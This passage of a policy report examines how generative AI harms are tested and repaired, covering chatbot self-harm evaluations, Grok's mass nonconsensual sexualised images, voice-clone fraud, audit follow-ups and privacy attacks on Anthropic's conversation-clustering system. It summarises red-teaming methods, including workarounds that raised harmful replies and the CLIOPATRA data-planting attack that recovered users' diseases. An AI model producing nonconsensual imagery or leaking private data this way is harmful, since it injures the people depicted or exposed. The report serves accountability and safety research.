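In August 2026, OpenAI replaced that model with an updated GPT-5.6, whose main version did significantly worse on the self-harm simulation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) explains that online experiments had found no increase in undesirable replies, and that the company would investigate why the experiments and the simulation disagreed. OpenAI had also trusted evidence from live use over a warning from its own testing in April 2025. The live evidence was better this time because it measured how the model behaved instead of how much people liked it. But dangerous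 conversations are rare, and a small trial could easily miss a change in how the model handles them.

In September, OpenAI again reported improvement, finding that GPT-6 Astra did significantly better than its predecessor in conversations where typically no single message reveals that someone intends harm. Since May, ChatGPT has also kept short, temporary notes about serious warning signs to use in later chats. OpenAI says these measures improved safe replies across several suicide and self-harm conversations by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant. It does not give the starting level, so this could mean a rise from 30% to 42% or from 70% to 97%.

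Anthropic's results show the same gap between short and long tests. In 2025 it reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single requests from people in clear danger, but scored 86% in longer conversations about suicide and self-harm. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its new models handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. It largely fixed this by changing the instructions on its own website and app. A business that builds a companion app on the same model writes its own instructions, so it might not get the fix. According to Anthropic, by September the next model, Claude Mythos 5.1, was performing about as well as its predecessor in long conversations.

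Companies have checked some of these scores against their chatbots' replies in real use. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update cut undesirable replies in live traffic by 65% each for mental health and self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) examines published safety tests alongside 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot, but its researchers ran the tests without the classifier and crisis banner that protect the app's users.

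None of this work establishes that people became less deluded, less dependent or less likely to attempt suicide. Clinicians rated the replies but did not follow the people who received them, and Moore and colleagues warn against treating a good score on their test as evidence that a model is clinically safe. A company could test whether a new model changes loneliness and dependence by randomly assigning volunteers to the old model or the new one. A trial of a few thousand people could not detect a difference in deaths by suicide because they are too rare.

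## Sexualised images, fraud and other harms to people who are not users

Even a long simulated conversation tests only for harm to the user. Many victims of generative AI never used the product that harmed them. Someone else may have uploaded their photograph, or phoned them using a copy of a relative's voice.

Tests that score replies handle these harms badly. If a man asks for a picture of his neighbour in her underwear and gets it, a company that measures approval or time spent will count that as a success. A judge who sees only the picture can't tell whether the woman agreed to it, and so can't tell abuse from a swimwear advert.

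### Grok and the photographs on X

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI (since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence), has an account on X, Musk's social network. In December 2025 the company gave all users tools to generate and edit images, according to a Virginia lawsuit described in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). A user could ask Grok to undress the woman in a photograph, and Grok would post the result publicly. The woman could be a victim without having an account, because a friend might have posted the original photograph.

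Requests to Grok surged on December 31, when Musk shared a picture it had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to January 8, compared with about 312,000 in the previous nine. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by eye. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images, or 41%, were sexualised images of women.

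The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that Musk had sued in 2023 over earlier research, took a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the count of sexualised images as 12,995, and Conger and colleagues report that 101 of the sexualised images showed children. Grok made about 4.6 million images in those 11 days, so the Center's totals work out as:

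4.6 million × 12,995 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 3.0 million

4.6 million × 101 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 23,000

The second figure, 23,000, could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 because of sampling error alone. The definition is a bigger source of doubt, because the Center counted people in revealing clothing, including swimwear, so its total includes images that are not nudes. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, calls the 23,000 images child sexual abuse material, but some may fall outside the legal definition.

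AFP pointed out that the Center had not established how many of the people pictured had consented. The Guardian reports that in a smaller study, a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of more than 20,000 images. The exact total is uncertain, but there is little doubt that it is large.

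### What the company and the regulators did

On January 8, X limited Grok's image tools on its platform to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, though Virginia argues that the change "simply made that generation profitable". On January 14, the company announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. According to DW, it also said it would block users from generating such pictures where they are illegal.

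Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still supplied leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The separate Grok app and website remained more permissive. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks abuse images, found that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. A tester who tried only Grok's account on X in late January could have reported that the problem was fixed while it persisted in the app. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) covered the app, the website and the account, and rated Grok an unacceptable risk, but it appeared on January 22, after the surge in sexualised images.

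Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans. Thirty-five US attorneys general wrote to xAI on January 23, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). They asked xAI, among other things, to let X users control whether Grok could edit their content, which would not protect a girl whose classmate uploads her school photograph.

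Britain's Online Safety Act doesn't cover every chatbot, so it can miss part of a product. Ofcom opened an investigation into X on January 12 and could examine Grok on X, but Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the regulator could not investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology regulation, records that Ofcom planned a behavioural audit for February and March using its own accounts and devices.

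In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that Ofcom had found a fault in X's age checks for pornography, that X fixed it at once, and that it was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom has not yet announced any finding on the images.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act and has not announced a decision. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December 2026. On November 23, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies under their consumer protection laws. Virginia seeks $2,500 for each wilful violation and alleges that X misled the public in January about what its new restrictions prevented.

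### Whether the fault was unknown, untested or accepted

The company blames misuse, saying in a statement that it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to abuse the tool (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Musk had earlier said that Grok refuses illegal requests and that the company immediately fixes any bug exposed by "adversarial hacking".

The evidence on undressing adults is hard to reconcile with this. For *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. One, who worked on the image generator, had often seen requests to undress people since spring 2025 and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. Users also complained publicly, and one post in June drew more than 27 million views. Two people said that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned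 managers about sexual images of children and celebrities. If these accounts are right, the company had evidence of the problem about six months before it released the tool to everyone.

The company was also badly prepared to act on it. Siddiqui and colleagues report that xAI's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, and that X's safety staff struggled to work out whom to contact at xAI. X mainly caught child abuse images by comparing them with a database of known ones, which would not include a picture that Grok had just edited.

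For adults, "known and accepted" therefore describes the fault best. The company marketed a "spicy" mode, and Virginia alleges that the company told Grok in its published instructions to "assume good intent". For children, there is good evidence that staff knew of the danger, but less evidence that the company accepted it. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire* relays a 2025 Business Insider report in which staff said that Grok had sometimes generated child abuse material and that they had instructions to flag it for quarantine. However, Virginia alleges that the company also told Grok that words such as "teenage" and "girl" did not necessarily mean underage.

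None of these accounts establishes whether xAI tested the December feature before launch, what any test found, or who approved the release. Some of the former employees are anonymous, and no court has ruled on the states' claims. Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act. She argues that the reports should cover Grok, either as part of X or as a related system. In one report, X classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

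### Why testers can't simply ask for abuse images

A red teamer who gets a model to produce a sexual image of a child may have committed a crime, whereas one who gets it to give instructions for a bomb has only found a fault. The Illinois Attorney General describes a state law against using AI to create child pornography that involves real children or obscene imagery, and the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI* notes that Maryland criminalises both creating and distributing such material. In Britain, making an indecent image of a child is an offence even if the image is a realistic fake, and good intentions are not a general defence.

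Companies can test indirectly. They can check whether a generator will sexualise a consenting adult, and whether its age detector recognises children in ordinary pictures. They can also send a forbidden request, record whether the product accepts it, and stop the product before it generates an image, though lawyers may worry about even sending the request. These checks don't show whether a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography can combine the two, which it may be able to do.

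In November 2025 the UK government proposed to close this gap with an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. The amendment would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations to test, under safeguards, whether models can produce abuse images. The plan also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. It would permit such tests but not require them, and the children's charity NSPCC asked the government to make them mandatory. US federal law had no equivalent exemption for testers at the time.

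These legal limits do little to excuse what happened with Grok. A tester could have legally uploaded her own photograph and asked to see herself in a bikini. This would have taken a minute and revealed the capability used to make most of the images. The Pennsylvania Attorney General called the misuse "all too predictable".

### Cloned voices and fraud

In fraud, even the output can look innocent. Suppose a criminal copies a student's voice from a video and has the software say, "Grandma, I've had an accident, please don't tell Mum." A reviewer checking the output for harm would approve that sentence, which would be harmless in an audio drama. The grandmother hears it over the phone and pays through her bank, so the company that supplied the voice software sees neither the call nor the payment.

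Testers can check whether a voice-cloning product gets the speaker's consent before copying a voice. The product could, for example, require the speaker to read out a random sentence first. In 2025, the American nonprofit Consumer Reports tried six of these products and found that four had no meaningful technical barrier to copying someone's voice without permission.

Some victims lose no money. *Generating Harms*, by Fergusson, Geoghegan and colleagues, describes robocalls before New Hampshire's 2024 primary in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged Democrats to save their votes for November. It also points out that developers scrape personal information from the internet to train models, often without the knowledge of the people described.

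Other frauds use advertising. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect people from scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of deceptive adverts were shown billions of times in the EU. Some used AI-generated or manipulated content to make public figures appear to recommend investments. The Commission doesn't say what share did, so the totals don't show how much of this fraud used AI. Meta can still contest the finding.

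Official loss figures have the same limitation. Americans reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission, including $5.7 billion to investment scams and $2.95 billion to impostors. The FBI put reported losses to internet crime that year at $16.6 billion, but the two totals overlap. Generative AI could have played a part in any of these categories, but the agencies sorted losses by type of crime, not by the software used, so the totals don't show how much of the loss involved AI. Adding a question about AI to the complaint form would help only when victims could tell, and a victim may never learn whether a caller's voice was cloned or imitated by a person.

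Figures for fraud in general are easily mistaken for figures for AI fraud. Mökander and colleagues write that scammers using generative AI to imitate relatives' voices have taken millions of dollars from thousands of people. They cite a 2023 Washington Post article, whose totals of about 5,100 cases and $11 million covered phone calls from people posing as friends or family, whether or not they used AI. The frauds are real, but nobody has a reliable total for those AI made possible.

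### Models that anyone can modify

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can download and run it. A person can then remove the filters, retrain the model on pornography and use it on a home computer. The developer's red team never tested that version, and the developer has no account to suspend and no conversations to analyse. Mökander and colleagues note that people continually retrain open models and upload them again, making it hard to know which version to audit and when.

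Developers can do more before release. They can remove abuse images from the training data, where investigators have found them more than once, and test how long it takes to strip out their own safeguards. If that takes only an afternoon, they can withhold the model, since they can't recall copies once people have downloaded them.

Much of the resulting material is hosted outside the large platforms. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar content for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to such material, including 46 women, about one in six of the Parliament's female members. Only eight had a manipulated image that was still online. Twenty-two members appeared on pages that placed their portrait or biography beside a link to an AI tool. Some of the other results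 were search records for content that may never have existed. Shultz and colleagues say most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites that are not subject to the strictest EU duties, and they want the new ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models.

### What wider tests could catch

Red teams could include someone other than the user in their test scripts. Using photographs and recordings from consenting adults, they could check whether a product will digitally undress a stranger, copy a voice without permission or give out somebody's address. They would need legal authority to test fully for child abuse images. Scripted tests cannot show what a customer will do with an innocent-sounding recording after downloading it.

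An auditor could check that the company's risk assessment includes every chatbot built into its service, and that people without an account can report a sexualised image. The auditor could also time the removals, since Shultz and colleagues report that US and UK rules now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours. Their method starts from likely victims instead of likely prompts, and can find harm on sites that no developer controls. It works best for people with public names, and outsiders can't always use it on a large platform. Marsh, who works at the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked the nonprofit's research into sexual images made without consent.

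Aggregate usage analysis would easily have revealed the Grok problem, because thousands of requests to undress people form a large group. It would probably miss a boy who makes such pictures of one classmate, since systems such as Clio drop small groups to protect users' privacy. A voice company might notice many accounts producing pleas for emergency money, but would need information from banks or phone companies to learn which were frauds. The Commission suggests that Meta exchange warnings about suspicious adverts with banks and other trusted outsiders. That could expose frauds that no single company can see, including those made with open-weight models. It would only work if the criminal still has to advertise or collect the money through a company that shares these warnings.

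## Do findings lead to repairs?

If the former employees of X and xAI are right, managers knew for months that Grok would undress people in photographs. They needed a reason to act on what they knew, rather than a better test. Outsiders often try to create such a reason by publishing their findings and naming the company.

### Face analysis software, before and after an audit

The best evidence that publicizing flaws gets them fixed comes from an older kind of AI. In May 2017, for a study called Gender Shades, the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that classifies a photographed face as male or female. They used photographs of members of parliament, nearly half of whom had darker skin, whereas more than 90% of the people in some standard collections had lighter skin.

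Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy* reports overall accuracy of 87.9% for IBM, 90% for Megvii and 93.7% for Microsoft. But when the researchers separated the results by sex and skin tone, they found that IBM's and Megvii's software was wrong for one in three darker-skinned women.

In December 2017 the researchers sent IBM, Microsoft and Megvii a version of the Gender Shades paper that did not name any company, and in February 2018 they made the names public. IBM released new software 66 days after the first notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190. In August 2018 researchers repeated the test and added two companies.

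| Company | Named in Gender Shades? | Error on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

In the second test, all five companies' software misclassified lighter-skinned men 0.5% of the time or less.

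IBM and Microsoft mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, so it is reasonable to credit the audit with at least part of the improvement. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks, because nobody had tested those two in 2017 and they might have been improving at the same rate from a worse start. However, Kairos had responded publicly to the study, and its software still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women.

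The follow-up also showed that IBM had overstated its repair. In its own version of the test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what the outside researchers measured. IBM had counted only the answers that its software gave with at least 99% confidence.

Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) ran a further test in *Saving Face*, using pictures of 80 celebrities. By October 2019 Amazon had also been through a public audit and had released new software. Its accuracy at classifying sex now differed by only 0.5 percentage points between the groups it served best and worst. The gap was 0.25 points for Microsoft and 19.1 points for Clarifai, which no one had publicly audited. The pictures differ from those in the earlier tests, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but Amazon's result partly supplies the missing comparison.

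Raji and colleagues then tested the same companies' software on a different task, guessing a person's age, and found gaps of 29.5 points for Microsoft and 29.1 for Amazon. They suggest that public audits may push companies to fix their software only for the tasks those audits test.

### Why the result may not carry over to chatbots

Classifying a face as male or female is a narrow task, and the researchers could compare each answer with a label. The companies seem to have repaired their systems largely by training on more varied photographs, and anyone could check the result by running the same pictures again. A chatbot's tendency to encourage delusions is harder to repair, because reviewers disagree about which replies are bad and a change that improves one kind of reply can make another worse.

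The companies' interests also differ. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii were selling accuracy, and their repairs gave them a better product to sell by reducing overall error by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points. A company that changes its companion app to let lonely users leave when they say goodnight also improves its product, but it loses the time they would have spent talking to the app.

The repairs did not necessarily mean that fewer people were hurt, either. Raji and colleagues point out that classifying people by sex can harm transgender and non-binary people even when the software works as designed. More accurate face analysis can also be more useful for surveillance. The companies did more about surveillance in June 2020, when IBM left the market and Microsoft and Amazon stopped selling the technology to police, at least for a time. They acted after mass protests over racial equality,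 more than two years after the audit.

### Meta's test and the product it says it withheld

In June 2025 Meta's red team measured how often a chatbot broke the company's own content rules. The chatbot failed 66.8% of the tests on child sexual exploitation, 63.6% of those on sexual crimes, violent crimes and hate, and 54.8% of those on suicide and self-harm. The results became public in February 2026, when New Mexico presented them at the trial of its child safety suit against Meta.

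Damon McCoy, a New York University professor who testified for the state, said some of the conversations were so severe that he would not want anyone under 18 exposed to them. An early version of Axios' *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots* said the results applied to Meta's chatbots, which implied that children were already using the product the red team had tested. Meta replied that it had never launched the product, and that the tests were the reason.

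The same test results support opposite conclusions about Meta, depending on which account is true. If children were using the product, Meta knew of a serious fault and left it in place. If Meta is right, the red team found the fault, managers judged it serious and nobody was hurt, which is what developers say testing before release is for. A high failure rate in a test doesn't count against a company that acts on it. But the main evidence for why Meta held the product back is its own statement, and the public heard about the test only because a state had sued.

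Another part of the same case suggests that Meta did not always follow its safety staff's advice. According to *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, a news report on a court filing, the state alleges, based on internal documents, that Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. This allegation and Meta's account of the June tests could both be true, since a company can stop one product because of what its testers found and release another over their objections.

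New Mexico won its suit against Meta, and the state's own briefing, *State of New Mexico v. Meta*, puts the judgment at $942 million, including five years of measures to reduce the harm. The suit was mainly about the design of Facebook and Instagram and what Meta told the public about them, so the judgment doesn't settle the dispute over the chatbot tests. But it does give Meta a reason to make repairs whether or not its managers consider the problems serious.

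### What happened to OpenAI's promises for teenagers

Outsiders had an unusual chance to test a repair when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, because the company had said in advance what would improve. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran tests before and after the launch and gives the detailed results in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

Before the crisis tests, three child and adolescent psychiatrists reviewed 390 mental health prompts and judged that 201 called for a crisis resource. Testers then recorded whether each reply named a hotline, referred the teenager to a particular kind of professional, pointed to general medical help or suggested a trusted adult. The Institute did not measure how often its scorers agreed, but they are unlikely to disagree about whether a reply names a hotline.

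The overall fall in hotline referrals, from 33% to 23%, is less certain than it sounds. If the 201 prompts were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly:

1.96 × √(0.33 × 0.67 ÷ 201 + 0.23 × 0.77 ÷ 201) ≈ 0.087

A drop of 10 points barely exceeds a margin of about 9. The results for separate conditions are more informative because some changes are very large.

| Subject of the prompt | Replies naming a hotline before launch | After launch |
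|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |

The table suggests that something had made ChatGPT almost stop giving hotlines in reply to prompts about depression and start giving them in reply to prompts about drugs. A company that saw only the average might instead look for one fault that had made every kind of reply slightly worse. ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of the 30 prompts about ADHD, though the psychiatrists had judged that none of them needed one.

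Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused every direct request for romantic or sexual role play, and it generally declined to help with self-harm or extreme dieting. Developers have also tested refusals the longest. Clinical reviewers thought much of ChatGPT's advice in a crisis was sound, but it was much less reliable at connecting the teenager to someone who could help.

Other promises led to little change. OpenAI had said that ChatGPT should not imply to teenagers that it has feelings, but the Institute found that its replies to 168 prompts about friendship and growing up were mostly the same as before the launch, several of them almost word for word. When told that friends thought the teenager talked to it too much, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me," both before and after the launch. OpenAI's published rules also forbid first-person violent role play with under-18s, but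 testers still obtained it.

One change may have accidentally removed a protection. Before the launch, 28% of ChatGPT's replies to the crisis prompts ended with a question, often about whether the teenager was in immediate danger. Afterwards, only 2% did. A clinician asks a girl who has cut herself whether she is safe right now, but ChatGPT had mostly stopped asking. It still ended many replies with offers to continue the chat, although critics had complained that its follow-up suggestions kept people talking.

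#### OpenAI's reply

Fried (2026) reports in *Not safe for kids* that OpenAI welcomed independent evaluation but did not think these tests reflected how its safeguards work in practice. OpenAI's objections vary in strength.

OpenAI says its software can take up to two weeks to estimate a user's age, and the Institute's testers posed as 13-year-olds on adult accounts for only seven days. This is a fair point, since a longer test might have ended differently. OpenAI also says users get some extra protection while they wait, though less than in the teen version, but the testers saw no change. Even if the system works as OpenAI describes, a child who has told the chatbot her age could spend two weeks without the full protections.

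OpenAI also says that hotlines appeared more often for under-18s during the period in its larger-scale data. Both sides could be right, because the Institute measured the share of replies that named a hotline when testers sent the same 201 prompts. Total displays to real teenagers could have risen because more of them raised such subjects, or because ChatGPT showed hotlines to people who didn't need them, as it did with ADHD. To settle the matter, OpenAI would have to publish what share of the conversations that needed a hotline included one.

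The delay in linking accounts that OpenAI described could explain some of the missing parental alerts, though the Institute did not say how many accounts it affected. The Institute's other results suggest that alerts may now arrive sooner. In October 2025 Common Sense Media found that they often came more than 24 hours late. On a long-running test account in the summer of 2026, one alert arrived after three hours and another after three days. On a similar account after the launch, two arrived within an hour. Four alerts are too few to establish a trend, and faster alerts don't help a teenager whose first alarming conversation produces none. OpenAI also announced alerts about eating disorders on August 18 but did not switch them on until September 10, so parents who read the announcement could have relied for three weeks on alerts that were not yet active.

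The dispute over homework is about what counts as a fault. OpenAI told Fried that, after consulting teenagers and education experts, it intentionally lets teenagers leave Study mode, including during hours their parents have set. The Institute regards that as a broken parental control. With Study mode off, a new reminder to use it appeared in 91% of the homework tests, but ChatGPT still completed all 80 assignments, compared with about 80% of them before the launch. More testing won't lead to a repair until someone with authority over OpenAI decides that parents are entitled to a control their children can't turn off.

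#### A second test, with a harsher result

In November 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published *Safety Not Found*, its own test of OpenAI's child safety promises. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports that 41% of ChatGPT's responses failed the test. When testers used simple workarounds, the share of harmful replies doubled to 82%. ChatGPT wrote a farewell letter for a simulated 13-year-old, and it almost never alerted parents when a child appeared to be in crisis.

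CCDH's finding on alerts agrees with the Institute's, but its finding on content fits less well. CCDH reports that ChatGPT suggested ways to self-harm, which the Institute's testers generally could not get it to do. Both groups want OpenAI to do more, so a bias in OpenAI's favour can't explain the difference. The choice of prompts and the definition of a harmful reply probably explain much of it. To make repairs, OpenAI's engineers need the conversations themselves, sorted by what went wrong, and not just a figure such as "41%".

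The drop from 53% in CCDH's 2025 report, *Fake friend*, to 41% in the 2026 test also does not show that ChatGPT has become safer, because it could reflect the difference between a model and a product. *Fake friend* counted 638 harmful replies to 1,200 prompts sent through OpenAI's API. The 2026 test concerned protections such as parental alerts, which exist only in the consumer product.

CCDH also tested the reporting route open to ordinary users. In September 2025 it sent OpenAI 20 reports of harmful replies from the account of a simulated Irish teenager. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, it received one answer within two weeks, which did not identify the report or address the harmful content. OpenAI may have used the other reports without replying, as companies often do with complaints, but a teenager whose report went unanswered would have no way of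 knowing whether anyone had read it.

CCDH says its research is now helping Oregon, which sued OpenAI in November 2026. The lawsuit is another way that findings the company has disputed or ignored could lead to repairs. It also gives CCDH a stake in how the court interprets its numbers, and gives OpenAI's lawyers a reason to examine how CCDH obtained them.

### New York City's audit law

If publicity is unreliable, lawmakers can require audits, as New York City did for software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Under a law enforced since July 2023, employers that use such software must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants that they use it.

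In the months after enforcement began, researchers from Cornell University, Data & Society and elsewhere had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Many may not use such software, and the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool does so, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law. The researchers also noted that a company may have legal reasons to keep a poor result private, since publishing it could invite a discrimination suit.

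The city's enforcement did little to clear this up. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The city also relied heavily on complaints, but applicants whom a program quietly rejects are unlikely to know they have anything to complain about.

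Even full compliance would not have guaranteed repairs, because the law requires employers to publish the bias an auditor finds but doesn't itself require them to reduce it. California's Adam's Law goes further by requiring companies to act on the risks they identify, but it too gives them some say over when they need an audit. New York's experience shows the risk of letting companies decide whether an audit law applies to them. It is weaker evidence about audits that companies can't avoid, because so few employers produced an audit at all.

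### Which findings companies act on

A precise measurement helps get a problem fixed. Gender Shades gave each company an error rate that its engineers could try to lower, while the testers who felt uneasy about GPT-4o had no score to weigh against the good results from users. But measuring a problem isn't enough to get it fixed. At least one xAI employee had a good idea of how often Grok undressed people on request, and the company still released the tool to everyone.

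How much a repair would hurt the company's business probably matters more. Better face classification made the software easier to sell. Meta had no customers to lose when it held back an unreleased chatbot. Grok's image tools were attracting enormous use, and the company restricted them only after the pictures had become a public scandal. OpenAI is a partial exception, because it withdrew a version of GPT-4o within days even though users had seemed to like it. By then, though, the fault was publicly embarrassing the company, so leaving it in place would also have hurt the business.

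Repairs are also more likely when outsiders can show that they are possible. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found in its *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) that attempts to get harmful content succeeded about 2% of the time against Anthropic's model and 62% of the time against Google's Gemini. A newer version of Gemini did no better. Anthropic's result makes it hard for Google to argue that the problem is beyond current technology, though Google could argue that Anthropic's model refuses too many harmless requests. Gender Shades put similar pressure on IBM, Microsoft and Megvii by publishing their results side by side.

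Finally, somebody has to repeat the test. Without the follow-up audit, IBM's figure of 3.46% would have gone unchallenged, and without the Institute's second round, parents would have had only OpenAI's announcement that the teen version was safer. The second test should also include something the company doesn't expect, because a repair may be as narrow as Microsoft's, which closed the gap for sex but left a gap of 29 points for age.

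These cases don't show what share of findings companies repair, because lawsuits and leaks expose faults that managers ignored, while faults that engineers fix before launch leave no public trace. The 48% in the earlier invented example could be far too low for a careful company and far too high for a careless one. Companies could replace the guess by recording when they found each serious fault, what they decided, when they repaired it and whether the repair held up in a later test. They could publish the totals without telling attackers how to exploit any remaining faults.

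## Does aggregate analysis keep users private?

A company has to keep studying its users' conversations to check whether a fix works in real use. A published summary of those conversations might reveal something about a particular person. The conversations themselves, which the company usually keeps, might also reach someone who shouldn't see them. Research on privacy-preserving analysis deals mainly with the summaries, but the largest known privacy cases involve the conversations.

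### Two tests of Anthropic's system

In 2026 two teams tested Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), which sorts conversations with Claude into groups and describes each group. Their results look contradictory.

*CLIOPATRA*, a paper by researchers at University College London, the University of California, Riverside, and Google, describes an attack on a copy of the system built from its published design. The researchers gave the copy 1,000 public chatbot conversations and one invented conversation in which a person mentioned their symptoms and disease. The attacker knew the person's age, sex and one symptom, had a list of possible diseases, and could add their own conversations. The attacker then tried to learn the disease from the group descriptions. The researchers repeated the attack for 100 invented people.

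The attack's success depended heavily on which language models ran the system. The main reported result, that the attack recovered the medical history in up to 65% of cases, matches the figures for Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. With Qwen, an attacker who named a disease only when the descriptions pointed to one answered for 65 of the 100 people and was right about 98% of the time. With Claude models, for which Anthropic had written the system's instructions, the same attacker answered for only 17 people but was right every time. A guess based on the same background facts, without the descriptions, would have been right for about four of those 17.

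The attack also became harder as the number of conversations grew. Against the Claude version, an attacker who knew five symptoms recovered the diseases of 26 of 100 targets when the system analysed 1,000 conversations, eight when it analysed 10,000, and two when it analysed 100,000. With only 100 targets, the true rate at 100,000 conversations could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. The researchers consider even two recovered diseases a serious breach, because a privacy system should protect everyone whose data it uses.

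The system's automated privacy check did not stop the attack. Across the four families of models, the researchers collected 163 descriptions from which the attack had confidently extracted a disease. The auditing model flagged none of them and gave 58% its top score for privacy. Its explanations were that the descriptions contained no names or addresses and that the ages and symptoms were common. Each detail is common on its own, but a colleague who already knows a man's age and symptoms could recognise him from the combination. When Anthropic tested the system in 2024, no group description scored below 4 out of 5. That result now looks less reassuring, because a model using the same scale missed all of these leaks.

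Anthropic now lists learning that an identifiable person has a serious medical condition among the harms the system must prevent. This weakens an objection Anthropic could make, that a disease without a name attached isn't private information, although the original instructions to Claude mention names, locations and phone numbers but not illnesses. The researchers also tried the attack on 100 invented requests for software help, each containing a secret access key, and recovered 56 of the keys.

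#### The Imperial College audit

Anthropic ran its own test by giving a team at Imperial College London the group descriptions it was about to publish from its pilot with outside researchers. The team had two weeks, $1,000 in Claude credits with an offer of more, and a document describing the kinds of attack the system should withstand, but it could not identify any users.

The team linked one group to a popular open-source project because Claude's description kept phrases distinctive to that software. Anthropic doesn't count this as a breach, since many unrelated people use the project. It still plans to raise the minimum number of users in a group substantially and to run the team's linking method on future releases before publishing them.

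Anthropic based its hypothetical attacker on the "motivated intruder" used by the UK's data protection regulator, a competent person who will search any public source to identify somebody. Anthropic's attacker also knows how the system works and has the best available AI models. An attack can succeed without singling out one person. Narrowing a group to 20 real people would matter little if they had asked about swimming, but a great deal if they had asked how to leave a partner.

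| | *CLIOPATRA* | Anthropic's audit |
|---|---|---|
| Material | A copy of the system, with public and invented conversations | Descriptions drawn from about 750,000 real conversations |
| What the attacker knows about the target | Age, sex and at least one symptom, possibly from a friend | Whatever a member of the public could find out |
| Can the attacker plant conversations? | Yes | No |
| Is the target's conversation in the data? | Always | Only if random sampling picked it |
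| Do people check the descriptions? | No | Anthropic's staff read every one |
| Result | Diseases recovered for some targets, with near certainty | Nobody identified |

Both results can be correct because the two teams tested different kinds of attacker. The Imperial team received finished descriptions, so it could not have planted anything. Its failure to identify anyone is good evidence that those descriptions are safe from an outsider who only reads them. *CLIOPATRA* shows that the system's design can fail against someone who can influence its input.

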